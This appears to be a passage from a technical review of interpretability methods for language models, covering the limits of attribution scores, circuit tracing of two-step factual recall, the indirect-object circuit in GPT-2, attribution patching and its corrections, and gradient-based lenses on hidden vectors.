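- The baseline lies at least partly outside the range of changes that the user is asking about. An all-zero baseline usually does.
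- The class of possible models is rich enough to contain functions that behave in any way the user might be testing for near the real input and are made of a few linear pieces elsewhere. Neural networks of moderate size meet this condition.

Suppose the user has a rule for deciding from the score whether the output would rise or fall. Let $p$ be the rule's lowest probability of being right over all models in the class whose output rises, and $q$ its lowest probability over all those whose output falls. Then

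$$p + q \le 1$$

Tossing a coin already reaches this limit, with one half for each. For any two behaviours near the real input, Bilodeau and colleagues construct two models, one with each behaviour, that have the same score, like A and B in the table. A rule that uses only the score must therefore give the same answer for both.

Sarpong and Commey overstate the result when they describe it as showing that no attribution method can meet a small set of reasonable requirements at once. Integrated gradients and SHAP meet both requirements in the theorem, but meeting them doesn't help with this question. The theorem also doesn't show that the scores are wrong as contributions. Model B's output is 1 higher than at its baseline, and its single input accounts for the difference.

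The theory does rule out some common inferences. A positive score doesn't guarantee that more of a feature would raise the output, and a score of zero doesn't guarantee that the feature has no effect. Bilodeau and colleagues cite a study of clinical trials that took Shapley values near zero to mean that certain eligibility criteria had no effect on the measured survival benefit. The equivalent mistake with a prompt would be to conclude that a word can safely be changed because its score is zero.

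Bilodeau and colleagues also studied average behavior, because a worst-case guarantee might matter little if trained models rarely came close to that case. For a family of simple one-input polynomials with a random coefficient, they prove that the sign of the score disagrees with the direction of the output's response between 25% and 50% of the time.

They then trained ten networks on each of eight datasets, five tabular and three of images. They changed one feature at a time by up to 10% of its range and checked whether the scores predicted the network's response. SHAP and integrated gradients did about as well as guessing in almost every experiment. On tabular data, plain gradients, SmoothGrad and LIME sometimes did much better, probably because these networks were simple and the test used only small changes. On images, every method did about as well as guessing. None of the datasets contained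 text, so it is still unknown how often these failures occur with prompts.

### Asking the model directly

Bilodeau and colleagues' main advice is to define the question and then test it by running the model. To find out whether a feature matters within some range, a user can sample values from that range and see whether the output ever moves. If the output can change by at most *L* per unit of input, and the user wants to detect a change of at least $\varepsilon$ within a range of size $\delta$, then *n* random samples detect it with a probability of at least

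$$1-\left(1-\frac{2\varepsilon}{L\delta}\right)^n$$

and they never raise a false alarm. With $L=1$, $\varepsilon=0.01$ and $\delta=0.05$, five samples are enough for a probability of 92%. But the cost grows exponentially with the number of features that vary together. For ten features, Bilodeau and colleagues put it at roughly 20,000 runs for a probability above 90%.

Questions about prompts are often narrower than that. Someone who wants to know whether the model would still answer "Germany" if "Paris" replaced "Berlin" can run the model once more with that change and doesn't need attribution scores. Scores are more useful when a prompt has 2,000 tokens and the user doesn't yet know which replacements to try.

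The other reply is to optimise for the question itself. *Matryoshka Attribution* (Arora, Acharya and colleagues, 2026) does this by learning a mask that minimises a loss the user chooses, so the theorem does not apply to its method.

### How people read highlighted words

Attribution scores are usually shown as coloured words, which people can misread, and none of these tests measure that error. In 2022, Hendrik Schuff and colleagues asked people how important highlighted words had been to a model. The answers depended partly on irrelevant properties such as word length, even though the colour already showed the score.

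Neighbouring words also influence how people interpret highlighted text. Kamp and colleagues cite a 2023 user study by Alon Jacovi, Schuff and others, in which the perceived importance of a highlighted token varied with the token itself and its position. A method that favours the start of a text, as plain gradients did in the random-label experiments, could therefore mislead readers both through its scores and through how they interpret the colours.

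## What internal methods show that scores over the prompt cannot

Completing the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" requires knowing that Dallas is in Texas and that the capital of Texas is Austin. A language model that answers "Austin" may have looked up these two facts in turn, or it may have memorised a direct link between "Dallas" and "Austin". Attribution scores would probably be high for "Dallas" and "capital" in both cases. There can't be a score for "Texas", because the word isn't in the prompt.

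Editing the prompt also doesn't show whether the model identifies the state before the capital. If "Oakland" replaces "Dallas" and the model answers "Sacramento", it may have identified California first or recalled a memorised link between Oakland and Sacramento. To find out, researchers have to look for a representation of Texas inside the model when it processes the original prompt, and test whether the answer depends on it.

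### Finding Texas and replacing it

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) did this with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*. Single neurons are hard to interpret because each typically responds to several unrelated things, so they trained a substitute for the feed-forward layers that approximates their output with 30 million features, only a few of which are active at a time. They labelled each feature by reading the texts that activated it, and grouped related features by hand.

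For the Dallas prompt, they then traced how the active features affected one another and the output, producing a feature attribution graph. In this graph, the "Dallas" features activate "Texas" features, which combine with the "capital" features to promote "Austin". The graph also contains a shortcut alongside the two-step route, so the two explanations aren't mutually exclusive.

The graph describes the substitute model, so Lindsey and colleagues tested its predictions on the original model. When they suppressed the "Dallas" features, the "Texas" features weakened and the model output other state capitals. When they suppressed the features that promote capitals in general, the model output an answer that wasn't a capital.

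For the most direct test, Lindsey and colleagues identified "California" features using the same prompt with Oakland in place of Dallas. They then ran the Dallas prompt, suppressing the "Texas" features and activating the "California" ones. The model answered "Sacramento", although the prompt still mentioned Dallas. Similar swaps worked with places that are not US states, though some needed stronger interventions.

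These were a few chosen substitutions in one model. *MicroLens* (Zahedi, Zhu and Wu, 2026) reports a larger test on Gemma-3-4B-it, an open model with 34 layers. The test used the Jacobian lens, which estimates how a small change to a hidden vector at a given layer affects the output on average. The lens gives every word a direction at that layer, so a researcher can check which words a vector represents and exchange one for another.

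Zahedi and colleagues changed the hidden vector at the position of "Dallas" in layer 21, removing its component along the "Texas" direction and adding a larger one along the "California" direction. The model had given "Austin" a probability of 92%, and after the change it gave "Sacramento" 89%. Across 40 pairs of US cities, the swap produced the new state's capital 92% of the time. For cities elsewhere, swapping the country worked 98% of the time, while random changes to the vector never worked. Swapping the city direction instead of the state direction worked in only 65% of the US pairs, so by that layer the answer seems to depend more on the state than on the city's name.

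The test covers only questions the model answered correctly, which were 25 of 46 about US cities and 30 of 51 about others. Most of the wrong answers stopped halfway, such as "Florida" for the question about Tampa. These errors suggest an intermediate step without a look inside the model, but they can't show that the correct answers went through one. *ADAG* (2026) mentions earlier work that found a very similar two-step circuit in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, so the mechanism isn't limited to one company's models.

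### Five internal methods and the evidence they need

Researchers have several ways to look for something like the "Texas" representation. These methods differ in whether the researcher has to know in advance what to look for, and in how much a positive result proves.

**Probing** starts with a known property, such as whether a city is in Texas. A researcher collects hidden vectors from prompts about cities inside and outside Texas and trains a simple classifier to tell them apart. Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let’s Try To Learn About Mechanistic Interpretability Techniques* describes a simpler version, which averages the activations from many texts about cats and treats the result as the direction for cats. A probe needs labelled examples, and it should also work on examples it wasn't trained on. If it does, the vectors contain the information, but the model may not use it.

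**Activation patching** is a causal test in which the researcher runs the model on two matching prompts, copies a hidden vector from one run into the other, and checks whether the output changes. Zahedi and colleagues did this with the Oakland and Dallas prompts. Copying the vector at the city's position changed the answer in every layer up to 24 and had no effect from layer 25 on. The pattern was reversed for the last position. So the information that determines the answer moves from the city's position to the end of the prompt at around layer 25. But patching by itself can't show that the relevant part was the U.S. state, because it copies everything in the vector.

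**Sparse autoencoders** look for concepts that nobody has named in advance. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that rebuilds a hidden vector *h* from a large dictionary of directions $d_k$:

$$h \approx b + \sum_k a_k d_k$$

Here *b* is a constant vector. Training rewards accurate reconstruction and penalises large activations $a_k$, so most of them end up at zero. Each direction in the dictionary is a feature. The method needs many hidden vectors, and then a label for each feature of interest, which is a hypothesis until someone tests it. The substitute that Lindsey and colleagues trained is a transcoder, a closely related model that predicts the feed-forward layers' output instead of reconstructing its input.

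**Circuit tracing** connects such features into a graph for one prompt. *Circuit Tracing*, the companion paper to the Dallas study, developed the technique on an 18-layer model. Tracing finds intermediate steps and the routes between them, but it needs the trained substitute, labels for the features, and interventions on the original model.

**Representation engineering** starts with a behaviour or concept that the researcher wants to detect or control. In a simple version, the researcher subtracts the hidden vector for one prompt from the vector for a contrasting prompt and adds the difference during later runs:

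$$h' = h + \alpha\,(h_a - h_b)$$

The number $\alpha$ sets the strength. If the behaviour changes as intended, the direction influences it. But the contrasting prompts may also differ in ways the researcher didn't intend, so evidence that other behaviour stays the same is as important as evidence that the target behaviour changes.

Researchers combine these methods because each misses something that another can detect. A direction may be easy to find and still have little effect. Goel, Kauvar and Turner report in *Downstream Connections Predict Which Features Will Steer Model Behavior* that a feature's connections to later parts of the network help predict whether adding it will change what the model does.

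### Readable but not used

The Dallas prompt is a clear example of that problem. In Gemma, the Jacobian lens shows "Texas" at "Dallas" and, from layer 23, also at the last token, shortly before "Austin" appears there. A map of the readings would suggest that the model moves "Texas" to the last position and looks up its capital there.

Zahedi and colleagues tested this by swapping the representation of the state at the last position. The model then gave the new state's capital in at most 8% of the US pairs, and on the Dallas prompt it answered "California" instead of "Sacramento". They conclude that the model works out the capital from the representation at "Dallas", and that the one at the last position is readable but not used for this.

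The readings were misleading for other countries too. At the last position, the capital usually became readable no later than the country. Zahedi and colleagues say a memorised link from city to capital would produce this pattern. Yet swapping the country at the city's position changed the answer in 98% of cases. If the model had used a link that bypassed the country, the swap should not have changed the answer, unless the direction for a country also carries information about its capital.

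They also looked at questions that Gemma answered step by step. Before the model had written any reasoning, the lens ranked the final answer first somewhere in the question for 43% of correctly answered questions that combine two facts, and for 63% of those that require a series of deductions. For both types, a plausible wrong answer ranked first at most 5% of the time. For puzzles about putting objects in order, the correct answer ranked first only 5% of the time, less often than a wrong one.

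Token influence graphs can't detect whether the model already represented the answer before it wrote the steps. If the written steps are enough to derive the answer, the graph will attribute the answer to them either way. But Zahedi and colleagues did not alter the early representations in this experiment, so we don't know whether the final answers depended on those representations or on the written steps.

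Internal methods can also explain why a token with no obvious meaning matters. Lindsey and colleagues studied a couplet in which Claude 3.5 Haiku had to rhyme a second line with "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active at the line break, before the second line began. Changing those features there altered the last word of the second line, but the same change at any other token had no effect. A prompt score might well be high for the line break, as it was for many line breaks in Dong and colleagues' influence graphs, but a reader could not tell from the score that the line break held candidate rhymes. Lindsey and colleagues found such planning features in about half of the poems they examined.

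### A circuit for "Mary"

An internal account can also consist of attention heads rather than features. In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) studied how GPT-2 small, which has 12 layers of 12 heads, completes prompts like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The correct answer is "Mary", the indirect object. They explained the logit of "Mary" minus the logit of "John", which averaged 3.56.

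Scores over the prompt could show that "Mary" supports the answer and, if the method doesn't freeze attention, that the second "John" does too, but not how the second "John" contributes to the prediction. To find out, Wang and colleagues worked backward from the logits using path patching, a variant of activation patching. They replaced one head's output with its output for a version of the sentence with three unrelated names, but only along the direct route to a chosen later component. If this lowered the logit difference, that route mattered.

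They found three main steps:

- At the second "John", some heads detect that the name has occurred before.
- At the last token, other heads pick up this signal and change the queries of the heads that will copy a name, so that those heads avoid "John".
- The copying heads, called name movers, attend mostly to "Mary" and raise its logit.

The signal from the second "John" contains both the repeated name and the position where the name first occurred. These always go together in an ordinary prompt, so token scores can't separate them. Wang and colleagues separated them by patching and found that the model mostly marks where the repeated name was. When they altered the position information from the heads that detect repetition, the logit difference fell almost as much as when they patched the heads that pass the signal on. When they changed the name but kept the positions, the effect was less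 than 8% as large.

If the model relies on repetition, as this account predicts, it should make more errors when the prompt mentions both John and Mary twice. Wang and colleagues tested this by inserting a remark such as "Mary had a good day" before the part where John gives something away. GPT-2 small then ranked the wrong name higher 23.4% of the time, compared with 0.7% for ordinary sentences. An additional mention of John made the error slightly rarer. Wang and colleagues admit that someone could have found this weakness without the circuit.

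The complete circuit has 26 heads in seven classes. To test it, Wang and colleagues replaced the output of every head outside the circuit with its average over sentences with unrelated names. The circuit kept 87% of the original logit difference. They call this faithfulness, but it is closer to sufficiency, as the term is used in removal tests.

Redundancy is as much a problem for internal methods as it is for scores over prompt tokens. When Wang and colleagues disabled all the name movers, the logit difference fell by only 5%, because other heads compensated. A smaller circuit without these backup heads matched the full model more closely than the 26-head circuit did, but removing parts of both the smaller circuit and the full model showed that the smaller circuit was incomplete.

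The larger circuit failed the hardest version of that test. Wang and colleagues searched for the sets of heads whose removal would affect the circuit and the full model most differently. The worst set they found gave a gap of 3.09, or 87% of the original logit difference. The circuit also leaves out the feed-forward layers, although GPT-2 small can't do the task without them.

Finally, it describes average behaviour over many sentences, which doesn't always explain one prediction. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) reports a run in which GPT-2 small completed only 79.7% of such prompts correctly. A circuit that explains the typical success may not explain why the model got a particular sentence wrong.

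### Two networks with the same gradients

Gradient scores can't reveal a step like "Texas" because a derivative depends only on how the output responds to the input. If two networks compute the same function, all their derivatives with respect to the input are equal, even if their intermediate steps differ.

Take a toy model with three possible inputs, "Dallas", "Houston" and "Oakland", and two possible outputs, "Austin" and "Sacramento". One network stores the link from each city to its capital in a single matrix *C*. Another first converts the city into a state with matrix *A*, then the state into a capital with matrix *B*:

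$$A=\begin{pmatrix}1&1&0\\0&0&1\end{pmatrix},\qquad B=\begin{pmatrix}5&0\\0&5\end{pmatrix},\qquad C=BA=\begin{pmatrix}5&5&0\\0&0&5\end{pmatrix}$$

For the input "Dallas", which is (1, 0, 0), both networks give "Austin" a logit of 5, with derivatives of 5, 5 and 0. Gradient × input and integrated gradients with a zero baseline give "Dallas" a score of 5 and the other cities 0 in both networks. Leave-one-out and SHAP can't distinguish the networks either, because they too use only inputs and outputs. But the second network has a state that the first lacks, and replacing its value (1, 0) with (0, 1) changes the output to "Sacramento".

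Implementation invariance is the axiom that requires equal scores for equal functions. Any method that satisfies it must give these two networks the same scores, because no input can distinguish them. But the networks respond differently to edits. In the second network, we can give Texas a new capital by editing one column of *B*, which changes the answers for both Dallas and Houston. In the first network, editing the "Dallas" column leaves Houston's answer unchanged.

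No two language models compute exactly the same function, so the argument needs a version for models that are merely similar. Maiorca, Nelson and Locatello (2026), in *Emergent Structure in the Marginal Attention Space of Language Models*, prove one. They define the influence of the token at position *s* as

$$j_s = \frac{\sum_{t\ge s}\lVert J_{t}^{(s)}\rVert_F}{\sum_{s',t}\lVert J_{t}^{(s')}\rVert_F}$$

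where $J_t^{(s)}$ is the matrix of derivatives of all the logits at position *t* with respect to the embedding at position *s*, and $\lVert\cdot\rVert_F$ is the square root of the sum of its squared entries. The influences of all the tokens in a text add up to 1. If two models' logits differ by at most $\delta$, their influences differ in total by at most some $\varepsilon$, which shrinks to zero as $\delta$ and the models' curvature do. The bound doesn't get worse for longer texts.

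The logits have to stay close even when any one embedding moves slightly in any direction. Agreement on real text alone isn't enough, since it puts no constraint on the space between word embeddings, where gradients live. The theorem also makes three assumptions:

- The models are smooth, meaning that their curvature has a limit.
- Every prediction depends to some degree on the token just before it.
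- The influence of earlier tokens fades with distance.

Smoothness is essential because two functions can have nearly equal values everywhere but very different slopes. Adding $0.01\sin(1000x)$ to a function changes its value by at most 0.01 but can change its slope by as much as 10.

The experiments by Maiorca and colleagues fit the theorem. They compared 16 models from six families, using an approximation to the influence measure. Each model's ranking of the tokens in a text had an average correlation of 0.77 with the consensus of the others. Among models with the same tokenizer, pairs with more similar logits agreed more. Mamba and RWKV-4 models, which have no attention mechanism, had influence patterns much like those of transformers. Evidently, the same tokens can influence the predictions of models that compute those predictions in very different ways.

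Maiorca and colleagues measured how much attention each token received in 67 models, weighted by the length of the vectors that the attention moved. When they summed this over heads, the ranking of a text's tokens was similar across models, with a correlation of 0.87 between each model and the consensus. The distribution of this total across heads was stable within a model but differed considerably between architectures.

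However, the influence measure sums over every later position, so a token can have high influence because it affects many words, even if it hardly affects the one we want to explain. The theorem therefore doesn't guarantee that two models will have similar scores for a single prediction, and it doesn't cover the signs of scores. It does lend some support to using an open model as a stand-in for a closed one, as Tang and colleagues did with conversations from GPT-4.1, but only if the two models' predictions are very close.

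### How external is an external explanation?

The same-function argument doesn't apply to every method that scores prompt tokens. Relevance propagation and vector-based methods depend on the network's individual operations, so they can give different scores to two networks that compute the same function. You and colleagues give the example of a product multiplied in two different orders.

But these methods report one number per token, and nobody could tell from that number alone which order the program had used. Likewise, if a vector-based method gave "Dallas" a score of 6 for the logit of "Austin", nobody could tell from the score whether the contribution had passed through a representation of Texas.

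Attribution methods are external to different degrees. Leave-one-out and plain gradients use only the function from input to output. Relevance and vector-based methods also use the internal calculation, and condense it into token scores. The contribution vectors behind those scores contain more information than the scores. For example, a researcher could stop at layer 21 and check whether the vector that "Dallas" contributes at its own position points in the "Texas" direction. If it does, that is an internal finding, even though the arithmetic comes from an external method.

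The Jacobian lens is an internal method built from gradients. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, describe a version that also uses relevance propagation in its backward passes, and report that it reveals the intermediate steps of a model's reasoning more reliably than the original.

### The limits of internal accounts

Internal methods can show things that token scores can't, but they often fail to produce an explanation. Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The published cases are successes, and even their graphs cover only a small part of what happens in the model. Each graph also contains error terms that nobody can interpret, because the substitute model doesn't reproduce the original model exactly.

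Like most vector-based scores, the 2025 graphs hold attention patterns fixed, so they don't explain why the model attended to "Dallas". *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) later introduced a way to explain attention patterns by interactions between features and to include these explanations in the graphs.

Causal tests can be less independent than they look. In the Dallas study, the intervention method fixes the altered features up to a chosen layer, which guarantees that their direct effects on other features before that layer agree with the graph. Lindsey and colleagues therefore rely most on changes in the model's answer, such as the switch to "Sacramento".

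Labels are another weak point, because even a reasonable one can leave out part of what a feature represents. One of the "Texas" features in the Dallas graph, for instance, is active on text about law and government in Texas. Astral Codex Ten gives the example of a feature labelled "God" that might be active on any vaguely religious text, or on text with no logical connection to religion. It adds that different teams obtained different features from the same model, and that lie detectors built on features generally did no better than simpler methods.

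AI tools are making it easier to label a model's internal parts. *ADAG* automatically groups and describes the features of a graph, which earlier researchers did by hand. Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all* reports that Nick Cammarata, a researcher at the startup Goodfire, used such tools on a random sample of 500 neurons in GPT-2 XL. In October 2026 Cammarata estimated that about 70% of them had one main meaning. In 2023 he had interpreted only 1.7% of the model's neurons. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind objected that it will be hard to guarantee a complete picture, because a neuron with a harmless meaning can play a different role when combined with others.

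The work also takes far longer than computing scores. Once the substitute has been built, a trained person can usually understand a graph within one or two hours, not counting the tests that follow. Lindsey and colleagues regard finding nothing suspicious in the graph as very modest evidence that the model is safe, since the method could easily have missed the relevant computation.

The two best-known industry teams have changed their plans partly in response to such problems. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025) describes how Google DeepMind's team turned from ambitious reverse-engineering to problems where it can measure progress directly. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) announced a similar change at Anthropic, whose team had long aimed to understand networks fully by splitting them into interpretable components. The team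 now gives more weight to research likely to help safety work immediately or within 6 to 18 months.

One reason Lindsey gives for the change is that newer models can solve harder problems without writing out their reasoning. Scores over prompt tokens and generated text can't identify a reasoning step that never appears as text, so this trend makes internal methods more necessary.

People who use a model can rewrite an instruction or remove a misleading passage, but unlike those who build it, they usually can't suppress a feature. A user could come up with a clearer instruction from Tan and colleagues' scores for the forbidden comma, for example, and those scores required no labelled features. An account of the heads or features involved would be more useful to someone trying to repair the model.

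Investigators of a serious failure may need both internal methods and scores over the prompt. Lindsey writes that Anthropic's investigations of unwanted behaviour often depend on what was happening inside the model when it acted, or on which factors in the context drove its decision. Only an internal method can answer the first question. Scores over the prompt are a natural place to start on the second, and investigators can then test what the scores suggest by editing the context.

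## Using gradients and contribution vectors on a model's internal parts

Gradients and contribution vectors become internal methods when applied to a model's internal parts. The backward pass that computes the gradient at a prompt's embeddings also computes it at every neuron, attention head and hidden vector on the way, so gradients can score these parts as well as the tokens. Contribution vectors can show what each token adds to a direction inside the model instead of to a logit.

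### Attribution patching

Attribution patching uses a gradient to estimate the effect that activation patching would measure. Take the prompt "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" and a contrasting prompt in which Mary gives the drink. Let *h* be an attention head's output on the first prompt and *h*′ its output on the second. The explained output *f* is the logit of "Mary" minus the logit of "John" on the first prompt. If *f* changes at a constant rate as *h* moves to *h*′, then

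$$f(h)-f(h') \approx (h-h')\cdot\frac{\partial f}{\partial h}$$

The score is the activation on this prompt minus the activation on the contrasting prompt, multiplied by the gradient. For example, if a neuron's activation is 3 on the first prompt and 1 on the second, and the derivative is 0.5, its score is 1. (Many papers reverse the sign.)

This is gradient × input with *h*′ as the baseline instead of a vector of zeros. Unlike the zeros, *h*′ is an activation the model produces. Like a foil, the contrasting prompt also determines what the scores explain. A head that only detects that a name should come next behaves identically on both prompts, so its score is zero.

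Patching each part separately takes one forward pass per part, so patching all 1,024 attention heads and about 459,000 feed-forward neurons in Llama-3.1-8B takes about 460,000 forward passes for one pair of prompts. Attribution patching scores them all with two forward passes and one backward pass, as Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024) explain in *AtP*.

### How accurate the estimates are

The estimates can be poor. In *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* (2023), the estimates explained only 27% of the variation in the true effects of connections between components, and were typically about twice as large as those effects. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?* (2026) reports no significant correlation between estimated and true effects in $\pi_{0.5}$, a model that turns images and instructions into actions. For one type of change to the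 input, the estimated effect was strongly positive but the true effect was negative.

Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, trace most of the error to nonlinearities in the layers after the patched part, rather than in the part itself. They add the next term of the approximation, which accounts for how the gradient changes along the way from *h* to *h*′:

$$f(h') \approx f(h) + \delta\cdot\frac{\partial f}{\partial h} + \tfrac12\,\delta^{\mathsf T}H\delta,\qquad \delta = h'-h$$

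*H* is the matrix of second derivatives. A multi-step version divides the distance into several steps and corrects each one. The table gives the average error for the five parts with the largest true effects, as a percentage of the range of true effects.

| Model and task | Attribution patching | One correction | Five steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, indirect objects | 18.1 | 12.0 | 3.0 |
| Pythia-410M, indirect objects | 22.3 | 47.5 | 18.0 |
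| Llama-3.1-8B, indirect objects | 19.8 | 8.4 | 3.5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, facts | 53.2 | 50.5 | 48.7 |
| Gemma-2-9B, facts | 60.8 | 57.0 | 56.9 |

On the indirect-object task, the errors are large enough to affect conclusions about a circuit. One GPT-2 head that detects repeated names ranked 7th by its true effect but 27th by attribution patching. The correction moved it up to 12th.

The correction barely helps on facts, which is puzzling because the multi-step version should converge to the exact effect with enough steps. Either the output changes very abruptly between *h* and *h*′, or the two calculations measure slightly different things.

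The correction also takes an extra backward pass for each part. Patching a part directly takes a single forward pass and gives the exact result, so it seems better to patch the doubtful parts.

*Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements* (Zhang, Zheng and Wang, 2026) patches some parts and uses the results to improve the estimates for the others. On a single prompt, the errors for many parts have the same sign, so the method patches a small sample, takes the median error and adds it to every estimate it hasn't checked. It uses the remaining time to patch the parts with the largest estimates. For neurons in Gemma-2-9B, this lowered the average error by 17% to 26% compared with using the same time to patch only the parts with the largest estimates.

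Errors also recur across prompts for the same task. On factual prompts, corrections learned from a few fully measured prompts reduced the error in each part's average effect by 75% to 79%. Zhang and colleagues project that the initial measurements will save more computation than they use within a few thousand prompts.

### Relevance patching

*RelP* (Rezaei Jafari, Eberle and colleagues, 2025) keeps the difference between activations used in attribution patching but replaces the gradient with the coefficient from relevance propagation. Its backward pass freezes normalisation, uses the ratio *g*(*x*)/*x* for the nonlinear function in feed-forward layers, and halves the gradient at the products in gated layers. It needs no more passes than attribution patching. The paper compares both methods with activation patching on 100 indirect-object prompts for each of eight models. For the feed-forward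 layers of GPT-2 Large, the correlation with the effects measured by activation patching was 0.006 for attribution patching and 0.956 for RelP. The gain was smaller for the feed-forward layers of Qwen2-7B, the largest model, where the correlation rose from 0.471 to 0.622. RelP did better in 23 of 24 combinations of model and component type. The exception was attention in GPT-2 small, where the correlation fell from 0.979 to 0.962.

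A modified backward pass that works well for tokens doesn't always work well for internal parts. GIM was among the best methods in removal tests on prompt tokens, but in Zhang and Wang's tests it estimated the effects of individual internal parts less accurately than plain attribution patching on 12 of 13 tasks. They note that GIM's designers had a different goal for internal parts, identifying the connections in a circuit.

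Jantsch and colleagues found a similar difference within their method, which can score heads and neurons without a contrasting prompt. Its token scores were best when at least half of the credit went to the values and the gated branch. For heads and neurons, the best share was only about 20%, with the rest going to queries, keys and gates.

They also compared their scores with exact patching for all 1,024 heads of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on indirect-object prompts. The correlation was 0.80, and the two methods shared 14 of their top 20 heads. The rank correlation over all heads was only 0.39, because about 900 of them have almost no effect and their order is mostly noise.

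### Learning which parts to keep

Attribution patching scores each part of a model as if the other parts stayed unchanged. A circuit, however, is a set of parts that has to work together when everything else is replaced. Arora and colleagues' method, Matryoshka Attribution, learns its scores by testing sets of parts in this way.

At each training step, the program picks a random number *k* of parts to keep. It turns every part's score $s_i$ into a mask value between 0 and 1:

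$$\alpha_i = \sigma(s_i + c_k)$$

The function $\sigma$ squeezes any number into that range, and the program chooses $c_k$ so that the mask values add up to *k*. Each part's activation then becomes a blend, with a share $\alpha_i$ of its own activation and the rest from the contrasting prompt. The program runs the model with these blends and adjusts the scores to favour the original answer. Suppose there are three parts with scores of 1, 0 and −1:

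| Part | Score | Mask value, *k* = 1 | Mask value, *k* = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0.55 | 0.86 |
| B | 0 | 0.31 | 0.69 |
| C | −1 | 0.14 | 0.45 |

Every mask value rises with *k*, so each larger set of parts contains the smaller ones, like the nested dolls the method is named after. A single list of scores therefore ranks the parts for circuits of every size.

The first training step recovers a form of gradient × input. When $\alpha_i$ rises slightly, the blend moves towards the part's own activation, so the output changes at the rate

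$$\frac{\partial f}{\partial \alpha_i} = (h_i-h_i')\cdot\frac{\partial f}{\partial h_i^{*}}$$

where $h_i^{*}$ is the blended activation. This is the attribution-patching product, computed in the blended run instead of the original one. All scores start at zero, so the first step changes each score in proportion to its product minus the average product. Subtracting the average doesn't affect the ranking. Averaged over all values of *k*, the first step gives a version of integrated gradients that puts the most weight on the middle of the path. In later steps, low-scoring parts are mostly replaced, so the gradients increasingly show how each part matters within the set that remains.

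In September 2026 the method ranked first on the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, which covers 12 combinations of model and task, with models of up to 8 billion parameters. Its average score for finding connections between components was 5.6, compared with 1.95 for the runner-up. To compute the score, the benchmark keeps only the top-ranked parts, replaces the others with their activations from the contrasting prompt, and measures how much of the original logit difference remains, averaged over circuit sizes.

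A circuit that exactly matched the full model at every size would score about 1. A score of 5.6 means the selected parts favour the right answer far more strongly than the full model does, presumably because the selection leaves out parts that work against that answer. The benchmark therefore gives higher scores to circuits that exaggerate the model's preference for the right answer than to circuits that match it.

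Arora and colleagues acknowledge that the score has no upper limit and that large circuits dominate it. They propose a second measure, which counts how often the model still ranks the right answer above the wrong one and gives more weight to small circuits. On that measure, the standard version of their method scored either higher than integrated gradients or slightly lower, depending on the type of component.

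Their rankings differed from those of the weaker gradient methods mainly for feed-forward blocks, and much less for attention heads. RelP also brought larger gains in feed-forward layers, so plain gradients are probably least reliable there. However, Matryoshka Attribution learns its ranking from many pairs of prompts, so its scores describe a task rather than a single prediction.

### Tracing an internal signal back to the prompt

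A probe can find a direction *v* inside the model that separates true statements from false ones, but it doesn't identify which words of a prompt activate it. Token-level DePass already splits the hidden vector at every position into one contribution vector per token. The probe's signal at position *i* therefore splits in the same way:

$$v\cdot x_i^{l} = \sum_k v\cdot x_{i\Leftarrow k}^{l}$$

If the signal is 5 and one token's vector contributes 4, most of the signal came from that token, even if it appears many positions earlier.

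Hong and colleagues used this to find misleading text. They added false information to questions, trained a probe to detect "untruthful" hidden vectors, and masked the tokens that contributed most to the probe's signal. An earlier method, TACS, masks tokens whose hidden vectors look untruthful. But a hidden vector also contains information from earlier tokens, so TACS may mask a token that only carries false information from an earlier one. Both methods masked the same number of tokens in each prompt. The table shows accuracy in percent on CounterFact, which asks for facts, and a multiple-choice version of TruthfulQA.

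| Model and dataset | Question only | False information added | TACS | DePass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B, CounterFact | 57.52 | 10.16 | 25.68 | 43.13 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, CounterFact | 60.63 | 3.30 | 16.03 | 59.16 |
| Llama-3.1-70B, CounterFact | 72.20 | 9.51 | 33.29 | 55.62 |
| Llama-2-7B, TruthfulQA | 66.10 | 33.05 | 43.57 | 46.51 |
| Qwen2-1.5B, TruthfulQA | 71.24 | 46.14 | 60.10 | 51.90 |
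| Qwen2-7B, TruthfulQA | 77.23 | 47.25 | 68.42 | 64.87 |

DePass did better than TACS in 10 of 12 model-dataset combinations. The exceptions were the two Qwen2 models on TruthfulQA, where DePass trailed by 8.2 and 3.6 percentage points. It never quite restored the accuracy the model had when given only the question.

The experiment shows that tracing the signal to its source helps locate misleading text, but not that the model uses the "untruthful" direction when it answers. Removing false information from a prompt should improve the model's answers even if it doesn't use that direction.

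### Reading internal directions as words

The *jacobian lens* page on Neuronpedia, a website for exploring the insides of models, introduces the lens with a question for a Qwen model: how many legs does the animal that spins webs have? The model answers correctly without writing "spider" first. The Jacobian lens is a way to look for that unwritten word in the model's hidden vectors.

The older logit lens multiplies a hidden vector from a middle layer directly by the unembedding matrix, as if it came from the last layer. This often gives nonsense in earlier layers, because the model represents information differently there. Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, first translate the vector with an average of gradients:

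$$J_l = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\text{final},t'}}{\partial h_{l,t}}\right]$$

The matrix inside the brackets measures how a small change to the hidden vector at layer *l* and position *t* affects the final hidden vector at position *t*′, where *t*′ is either *t* or a later position. The average covers all such pairs of positions in 1,000 prompts.

Suppose the hidden vector is (3, 0), and the unembedding rows are (1, 0) for "web" and (0, 1) for "spider". The logit lens returns "web". But if later layers typically move the first number to the second position, $J_l$ changes the vector to (0, 3), and the Jacobian lens returns "spider".

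The gradient from a single prompt would combine the vector's general effect on the model's output with effects specific to that prompt. Averaging over prompts isolates the general tendency. Attribution has the opposite aim, to measure the effect in a particular prompt.

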